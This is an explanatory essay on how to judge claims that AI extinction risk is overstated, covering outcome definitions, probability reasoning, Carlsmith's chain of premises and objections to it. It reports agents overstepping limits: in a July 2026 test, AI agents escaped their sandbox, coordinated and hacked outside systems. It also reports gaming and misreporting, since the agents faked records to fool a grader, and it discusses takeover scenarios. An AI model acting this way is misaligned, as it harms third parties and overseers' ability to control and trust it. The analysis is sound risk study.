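# Is the risk of a rogue general intelligence overstated? How predictions of unprecedented events can be judged and stated

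## What is being predicted, and what would it mean for it to be overstated?

A rogue general intelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad ability, at least equal to a human's, that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. Some researchers who build AI systems believe that such a system could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, and several estimate the probability as a percentage. Critics answer that the prediction is speculation, or that the percentages are not based on any method. No such event has happened, so nobody can settle the dispute by counting past cases.

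In September 2026 Evan Hubinger made an unusually definite version of this claim. He leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in line with human intentions and values. Hubinger's colleague Jacob Coxon had just resigned in protest at what Coxon called a race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest humans. Hubinger backed him in a post on X, writing that AI could kill all humans and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News quoted the post in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

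The sentence gives an event (the death of every human), a deadline and a minimum probability, which is more than most such claims offer, but it leaves much unspecified. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 80%. Hubinger attached no condition, such as whether governments step in or whether anyone builds superintelligence at all. He also did not say how AI would kill everyone, as GDN Online pointed out. People armed with AI could in principle do it, as could an AI system acting for itself, but his next remark, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, suggests that he meant the second. The estimate is his own and not the company's, as Financial Express noted in *'AI could kill all humans'*. His ally Coxon gave an earlier deadline, "the end of the decade", which is about six years before the end of Hubinger's ten years. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's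 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped "more than" from the headline and added "without proper safeguards" to the summary, a condition that the quoted post does not contain.

### Which outcome?

Four outcomes turn up in these claims, often under the single word "doom".

| Outcome | What happens | Who is left |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system | Possibly everyone |
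| Catastrophe | An event kills a large share of humanity | Survivors, who may rebuild |
| Extinction | Every human dies | Nobody |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity permanently loses its prospects, through extinction or in some other way | Nobody, or people with no way back |

Loss of control has the least fixed definition of these. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines it as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That definition does not require the loss to last. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by an international group of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires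 that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the definition. One of the alternatives in it is a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers an incident of July 2026, when a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. CBS News wrote that the model "went rogue", but it would count as a rogue general intelligence only if it also had human-level breadth and nobody could have stopped it. By the senators' wording, the chance of a loss of control within ten years is therefore already 100%, although the event that the safety reports describe has not happened and may never happen.

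Stix and her co-authors, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose sorting cases of loss of control by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. They concede that the boundaries are rough, but argue that without a shared definition people will raise the alarm over small incidents and the public will learn to dismiss large ones.

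The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that even an irreversible loss of control is not necessarily a catastrophe. An example would be a self-copying program that nobody manages to delete but that does little besides copy itself.

A prediction of catastrophe needs a threshold, and thresholds differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets its threshold at about 10% of the world's population "affected", with recovery still possible, and gives the 1918 influenza pandemic as an example. The pandemic meets that threshold but would not meet one of 10% killed, because it killed 50 to 100 million of roughly 1.8 billion people, or about 3% to 6%. For an existential catastrophe, the paper requires that humanity never recover its full potential. That includes extinction and a world in which everyone lives on under AI systems, or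 a totalitarian regime, that nobody can ever remove.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently give extinction the higher probability. In general, "A or B" is at least as probable as A alone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Any probability he gave for that wider event would be an upper limit on his probability for extinction. The gap can be large. Someone who puts 30% on loss of control, and thinks that one such loss in ten would end in extinction, puts 3% on extinction by that route.

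Press accounts often conflate different outcomes. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die", but Semafor reported his statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The informal term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of an AI disaster, is similarly ambiguous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be predicting different things.

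### Possible, likely, present, urgent

Someone who says AI threatens humanity may mean that a disaster is possible, that it is likely by some date, that present systems can already cause it, or that it deserves priority over other problems. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an event is possible. It holds unless something rules the event out, and it carries no date. A claim about likelihood needs both a date and a number. The everyday sense of "likely" is misleading here, because a forecast of just over 10% that AI will kill everyone implies an almost 90% chance that it won't. Hubinger did not say that extinction was likely in that everyday sense.

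Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and worried more about future systems that improve themselves. The 2026 safety report similarly found that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Showing that no present chatbot could overthrow anyone therefore does not contradict Hubinger. A laboratory test in which a model deceives its examiners also does not establish that the model could escape and survive.

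How much priority a risk deserves depends on its probability, the size of the harm, whether anyone can do something useful about it now, and what else the same effort would achieve. The 2025 safety report describes experts who think loss of control is only modestly likely but still want attention for it because it would be so severe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues instead that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, even though misaligned superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the takeover risk overblown and centralised control of AI the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The best-known public statement on the subject, which hundreds of prominent people signed in 2023, makes a claim only about priority.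 It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as it treats pandemics and nuclear war, and gives no probability or date.

### What a probability can mean

When an insurer gives young drivers a 5% chance of an accident this year, the probability is a frequency, based on counting drivers. A woman who gives her brother a 70% chance of marrying his girlfriend can't get her number that way, because the wedding is a single event. Her 70% is a degree of belief, or subjective probability. It means that if she could win a prize by betting either on the wedding or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, she should bet on the wedding if 60 balls are red and on the urn if 80 are. Every percentage given for human extinction by AI is also a degree of belief. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives 10% to 20% and says that anyone who offers such numbers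 is "just making a wild guess".

Beliefs can be based on frequencies. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new restaurants in a city close within a year. That frequency is the base rate, and the group it describes, new restaurants in that city, is the reference class. Suppose also that the rate is only 5 in 100 when the owner has run a restaurant before, but 40 in 100 on one particular street. An experienced owner's new restaurant on that street belongs to all three classes, and the records alone do not determine which rate applies to it. Choosing a reference class is even harder for a rogue general intelligence, because one person will compare it with earlier new technologies and another with the arrival of a more capable species.

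A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. For example, a traveller's first train might run late one time in five. She has a 50% chance of missing her connection if it is late and a 2% chance if it is on time, so her overall chance of missing it is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 12%. Both "50%" and "12%" are correct, but a listener who misses the "if" will overestimate her overall risk by a factor of about four. Forecasts about AI can be conditional too. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher in one survey saw about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone "if we keep building it". Someone who shares that belief but expects governments to halt the work should give a lower overall figure.

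An overall probability can also hide disagreement about the conditions behind it. A person who gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade, and extinction a 30% chance if it does, puts the overall risk at 12%. Someone who gives 90% and 13% for the same two events also arrives at about 12%, but would need different evidence to change that estimate.

Uncertainty can come from randomness or from ignorance. Before the toss of a fair coin, a 50% probability of heads reflects chance in a well-understood process. A coin bent by an unknown amount in an unknown direction also gets 50% on the first toss, in this case because the person tossing it does not know how it behaves. After ten heads in a row, the probability of heads stays at 50% for the fair coin but should rise above 90% for the bent one, assuming that every degree of bias seemed equally probable at the start. Forecasts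 about AI resemble the one for the bent coin. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such a number can change a lot on modest evidence, and a large change does not show that the forecaster was careless.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. One dry day does not prove her wrong. Testing calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and we will never have such a series for human extinction.

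Expected value combines probability with stakes. A house worth 300,000 dollars with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down this year has an expected loss of 300 dollars, so insurance at about that price is reasonable even though the house will almost certainly survive. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, give the usual formula for risk as the amount of loss times the probability of occurrence, but warn that it fits existential risks badly because the probability is speculative and the loss would affect everyone. A 1% chance of eight billion deaths has an expected toll of 80 million, so a risk can be enormous even when its probability is low. But if the true probability might as easily be 0.01%, the expected toll might as easily be 800,000, and the multiplication does nothing to reduce that uncertainty.

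### Three senses of "overstated"

People who say the risk is overstated may mean that the stated probability is too high. They may mean that the speaker claims more confidence or precision than the evidence allows, whatever the right probability is. Or they may mean that the presentation is too dramatic.

A prediction can be overstated in one of these ways without being overstated in the others. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a talk in which he put the danger at about one in three. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), the figure covered extinction or a "catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and Turner was candid about its precision, saying that it was an intuitive judgement and not the output of a formal model. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, a report of the same talk, applied the whole figure to the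 death of humanity, which is a more dramatic claim. Neither point settles whether one in three is too high. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Even a reader who shares his pessimism can object to the decimals, since they leave only one chance in ten thousand that he is wrong about a technology nobody has built.

Critics do not always separate the three complaints. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a tendency toward apocalyptic framing. These are faults of confidence and presentation. They weaken the case for any particular high number without showing that the true probability is low, and Bareis and colleagues themselves write that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven". Their review is also limited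 because they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and left out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place.

A risk can be understated in the same three ways. Someone who treats an unproven danger as having zero probability has still chosen a probability, and it may be too low. A figure of one in a million needs as much support as one of 99.99%. Reassuring claims can also be overconfident. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, and concluded that plenty of time remained for work on alignment. The claim about the agents of that summer was at least arguable, but the conclusion about time has held up poorly. Fourteen months later, Axios reported dramatic gains in AI's ability to speed up AI research,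 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Finally, a prediction can be presented too calmly. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport called the rhetoric of the September posts "deranged". Coxon made the opposite complaint, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private. Outsiders can't check what he heard, but if he is right, the public has been getting a milder version of these people's views.

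## Does the long chain of assumptions make the catastrophe improbable?

For AI to permanently take control from humanity, someone would have to build a capable enough system, its goals would have to conflict with human interests, it would have to act on those goals, and people would have to fail to stop it. Sceptics argue that a prediction with so many conditions is improbable even if each one sounds reasonable.

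The usual reference point for this chain is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. The paper sets out six premises about what it calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what gaining power over people would achieve. It does not have to match humans at everything, so the term covers more than general intelligence.

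| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
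| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps. The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage, for example, applies only if APS systems are feasible, in demand and hard to make safe. In that case, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy these systems anyway and put pressure on the others to follow. He gives only 40% to the next step, the disempowerment of everyone, because a trillion dollars of damage is far less severe, at about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and because a disaster of that size might get the world to act.

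The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for kinds of power-seeking that do not fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he does not seem to have published new figures for the individual steps. Treating the first two premises as certain would alone raise the product to about 10%.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had two doubts that no single premise captures. The first was that the whole story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are generally wrong. The second was that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues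 who already worried about it.

### What multiplication does to a chain

If each of six steps has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all six is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6%. At 90% per step it is 53%, so someone who finds every step very likely should think the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. To reach the 10% that Hubinger gave as his minimum, six equally likely steps would each need a chance of about 68%.

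A long chain of assumptions is a problem for anyone who argues by telling a story. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture, but no detail can make it more probable. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. The sceptic also needs to find only one weak step. If the catastrophe requires six steps and one of them has a 2% chance, the whole chain has at most a 2% chance, however strong the case for the other five.

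### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this way of estimating is a trap and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site he contributed to, illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

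Trump's win does not refute the forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and Arbital concedes that a low figure may have been reasonable in August. The mistake was more likely in the probabilities for the later stages. If Trump had already got through the first four stages, Silver would have been wrong about his appeal, and Trump's chances at the fifth and sixth would be much better than even. Silver knew he had to use conditional probabilities, but it is very hard to imagine a surprise and then change one's other beliefs as much as the real surprise would change them.

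For AI, this means that someone who doubts a misaligned system could do a trillion dollars of damage still has to consider what the world would be like if one had. The system would have got past its developers' tests, and earlier warnings would not have been enough to prevent the damage. Both facts make it more likely that people would fail again at the next step.

A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump never faced Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, because he had won enough delegates by then. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance by one route, and two other routes each have an independent 5% chance, the total is about 14%. For this reason, Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound. For instance, someone without any strong incentive might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity. But he wrote that he would be a lot less worried if one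 of his premises turned out false, so he does not expect the other routes to add much.

Whoever draws up the list also influences the estimate. People tend to avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a longer list usually produces a smaller product, and a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages. Listing the conditions for safety instead has the opposite effect. If humanity is safe only if six things go right, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety is 26% and catastrophe looks 74% likely. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland complains that Carlsmith's framing may bias readers toward low estimates because it focuses on how to avoid a catastrophe rather than how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Few people are consistent enough to give the same answer under both framings.

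Carlsmith tried to guard against these effects by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check because he knew his earlier answer and tried to make the versions agree. A comparison with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is more informative. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares called 5% "much too low". He also used three steps, but gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Both men multiplied three probabilities, so the length of the chain cannot explain the difference between their estimates. They disagree about how hard alignment is and how competently people would respond.

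Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether. But if someone says "30%" and refuses to break it down, nobody can find out which belief the number depends on or what evidence would change it. Bareis and colleagues criticise the literature on existential risk for relying on tacit assumptions, and an estimate that isn't broken down leaves all of its assumptions tacit.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method after Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as a bad example. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, that he saw no other plausible route to revival, and that he had hoped for a high answer. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier steps as having happened, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less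 seriously. But he noted that Yudkowsky's case rested on two examples. Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and according to Kaufman this works much better than guessing the total.

Businesses can measure those rates and correct them every week, but nobody has measured a rate for any of Carlsmith's six steps. Writing out the steps therefore makes the estimate easier to criticise but doesn't make it accurate.

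### Steps that stand or fall together

Suppose a forecaster thinks each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, there are 64 equally likely combinations. The risk ranges from one in a million, when all six values are low, to 53%, when all six are high. The mean is 1.6%, the same as for six steps at exactly 50%, but the median is only about 0.07%. Just over half of the mean comes from the combination in which all six values are high.

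Now suppose that one unknown fact, such as whether the available methods of alignment work, makes all six values high or all six low. The overall risk is then either 53% or one in a million, and the mean is about 27%. Each step on its own still has a 50% chance, but the overall risk is 17 times as high as before. Multiplying six 50% chances together gives the wrong answer here because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Someone who saw the first step happen should now suspect that all the values are high, and should put the chance of the second step at 82%.

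The same applies to safeguards. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model in which humanity is destroyed only if several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give a higher probability of doom than the model first implies, because the layers are related. Four independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time. If they always failed together, the figure would be 50%.

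The gap between mean and median explains a much-discussed low estimate. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control general intelligence at 1.6%, assuming that someone builds one. Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted its own estimates challenged. He asked 42 readers of online AI-risk forums to give probabilities for a chain modelled on Carlsmith's. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%, and when he asked for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

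Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he picked an answer at random for each of the six steps, possibly from six different people, and multiplied the answers. More than half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the product small and no high answer can make up for it. He summarised the results with the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. This average gives much more weight to very small risks than the arithmetic mean does.

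Commenting on *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone from the FTX Foundation objected that Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was the wrong number for making decisions. His example was a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet earns $5 on average and is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, at which the same bet looks bad. The arithmetic mean of Bates's simulated risks was 9.65%, six times his headline figure.

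Bates answered that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that any single average throws away the most useful information. Others in the discussion agreed with him that the geometric mean is a sensible default for combining several people's forecasts. But someone who must act without knowing which of several levels of risk is the true one needs the arithmetic mean, so the objection is right on this point.

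The simulation also fails if the steps are correlated, as Bates acknowledged. A respondent who thinks alignment is hard probably also thinks a misaligned system would be hard to contain. Mixing different people's answers removes that correlation and produces too many products that include at least one low number. Independent draws can't lower the arithmetic mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Something else, perhaps how Bates averaged the survey answers, must explain most of the drop from 18.7% to 9.65%.

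His broader point still holds after these corrections. A forecaster can, without contradiction, give a 10% chance of catastrophe and believe that the true risk is probably below 3%, as long as she takes seriously a minority of cases in which the risk is much higher. It is then important to find out which case is the real one. Bates found that the most informative question about this was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. His respondents also differed most on this question, with the self-described experts giving a 76% chance that containment would fail and the whole group 57%.

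### Would they seek power?

The argument for power-seeking usually starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because it helps with almost any goal, as money does for people. Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to such proofs and applies them to two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and one by Alex Turner and colleagues. Turner put the danger at one in three in October 2026.

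David Thorstad argues that nobody has proved that advanced AI will tend to seek power, but Carlsmith's case does not depend on such a proof. Carlsmith argued informally that a capable planner with the wrong objectives would often find power useful, without treating AI systems as perfect maximisers of some quantity. He also assigned only a 40% probability to the premise that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, because strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might do much to make systems safe.

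### Would people stop them?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed several objections from the popular media as numbered premises and tested them. One is the argument from human frailty. Its first premise is that AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious, so reducing those failings would reduce the risk. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers, because there are plenty of other reasons to reduce those failings.

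One reply is that people might need to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. Another is that separate research teams could each behave responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument could call this a failure to coordinate, and so a human failing too, but then every technological accident would count as a human failing and the first premise would be nearly trivial. The argument is about where to spend money, and it gives no reason to think the catastrophe less likely. If carelessness is as common as the argument assumes, some steps in the chain become more likely. Carlsmith's own 65% estimate for serious damage depends heavily on the least careful developers.

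The checkpoints argument challenges the probability more directly. It holds that humanity will have many chances to intervene before a superintelligence can do any harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful malevolent computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues point out that such a system would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres until somebody had automated the whole economy, and that people could reconsider at every stage. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.

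Swoboda and colleagues give little weight to checkpoints that come after superintelligence arrives, because it could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into protected networks and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. But this argument depends mostly on defining superintelligence as far better than humans in virtually every domain. The first dangerous systems could well be uneven, and one that was superb at programming but mediocre at deceiving people might get caught.

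They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising, but it requires developers to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate. They doubt that developers would do either. They point out that AI models have shown abilities that nobody predicted, and that no leading company joined the six-month pause an open letter called for in 2023. That refusal is weaker evidence than they suggest, because companies that ignore a letter may still react to an accident.

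Carlsmith takes such reactions seriously. He imagines AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, followed by recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans. He cites nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and the general refusal to clone humans. He also lists ways in which correction could fail. Progress might be too fast for anyone to learn from the accidents, safer systems might lose out to cheaper or more capable ones, and a system with long-term goals might behave well until doing so no longer served its goals. A sceptic who relies on checkpoints therefore has to show that the warnings would come early enough and be clear enough to act on, which the number of checkpoints alone does not establish.

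### Would intelligence be enough?

Another objection is that intelligence is not power. People get power from money, laws, weapons and the cooperation of other people, and the cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. Believers often answer that chimpanzees are stronger than humans, yet their fate depends on humans because humans are smarter.

Carlsmith himself finds that comparison far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. A human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that accumulated culture explains much of human dominance. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans developed, whereas people choose how they build and use AI.

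However, an AI system could use existing technology and institutions, pay or persuade people to work for it, and coordinate with copies of itself more closely than any human organisation can. Its power would depend heavily on how much control over money, infrastructure and weapons people had already given it. Some kinds of science would still need laboratories and slow physical experiments, and more thinking would not remove those delays. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a brilliant but isolated program could take over the world in a week, but it is weaker when applied to millions of systems that already do much of the world's work.

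### Would self-improvement run away?

In the most dramatic versions of the argument, recursive self-improvement gets faster with each round and soon takes AI far beyond human ability. Thorstad argues against this in a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find as research advances. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth also tends to stall at the slowest part of a process, and computers face physical limits. Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady improvements in what computers can do.

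The disagreement is about whether AI systems would get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each round of improvement makes a system 10% faster at research. If the next round is only 5% harder than the last, each round takes less time than the one before, and even an unlimited number of rounds would fit into 22 times the length of the first. Real systems would eventually hit some limit, but progress could be explosive until they did. If the next round is 15% harder, each one takes longer and progress slows down. Thorstad's examples make the second case more plausible, at least for fields where human researchers did the work. They do not establish how quickly AI research gets harder, and even a temporary burst of rapid improvement could be dangerous.

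Someone convinced by Thorstad should lower the probability of a sudden takeover. Carlsmith's estimate would change less, because he put little weight on runaway self-improvement and allowed for a gradual loss of control. Slower progress would still help in his scenario by giving people more time to notice and fix failures.

### Could anything kill everyone?

Extinction is the hardest outcome to reach. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its national security work, published a study of whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. The team began with the hypothesis that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. They concluded that causing extinction would be immensely difficult, but they could not rule it out. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, wrote in Scientific American's *Could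 AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than AI doom.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, argues that extinction could come long after people had lost control. An AI that nobody could remove would not need to act quickly. The physical difficulties that RAND describes are greatest while people can still organise a defence, so they are a much stronger objection to a sudden attack than to extinction caused by a system that already governs.

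The study therefore bears mainly on the step from losing control to everyone dying, which Carlsmith's chain does not include. A reader persuaded by RAND might put the probability of extinction at about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.4% for permanent disempowerment, and still leave his 5% for existential catastrophe unchanged.

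## What do present AI systems show about these assumptions?

Until recently, sceptics could point out that nothing in the chain had happened. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis lists three requirements for a takeover by superintelligence: sustained recursive self-improvement, systems with their own strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He looked for each in the record of 2023 to 2025, found none, and concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

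How much more sceptical they should become depends on what they should have expected to see by then. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI can improve itself explosively, and thinks that if it can, there was a 5% chance of this happening before 2026. If no explosion happened by then, her estimate should fall only to about 49%. El Louadi notes that sixty years have passed since the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. We can learn very little from most of those years, because no machine could do any AI research at the time.

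A lack of misbehaviour would be stronger evidence. If capable systems tend to pursue goals their makers did not intend, weaker ones should show signs of it well before any catastrophe, and clear signs appeared in the summer of 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, which work on a task in many steps and use software tools. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and was supposed to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each was meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

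METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, wrote the report after six days at OpenAI. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the given flaw does not lead to the flag. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message in an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. Other agents found the message and replied. Tens of thousands of agents were running at the time, and over the next five days about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

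About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

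### Were the agents capable and strategic?

METR usually measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this horizon doubles every seven months, which would make it about 3.3 times as long each year. But a model that succeeds half the time may still be useless for a plan that a single mistake would ruin, and no test can measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks.

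A horizon measured on agents working separately can also leave out what they achieve together. On the message board, they shared tools, copied each other's results and took assignments from a few coordinating agents. METR believes that they reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though it admits that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge. The agents also found previously unknown security flaws in the software OpenAI was using and in Hugging Face's systems. Finding them takes considerable skill, but it does not show that the agents were better than the best human hackers, which is the standard in Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system.

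El Louadi said the models of 2025 were narrow and had no strategic awareness. It is hard to describe the agents of July 2026 that way. In their written reasoning, they worked out that other copies were running in parallel, discussed how an automated grader would read the record of their actions, and looked for ways to falsify that record. METR studied roughly 1,300 transcripts and found faked command results in at least 96, although all the fakes it found were small tests.

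The agents' strategy was also poor. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without hacking anything. They did not submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have had a perfect score on the first night. Instead, they spent days attacking other companies to get around the check they expected.

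### What were they after?

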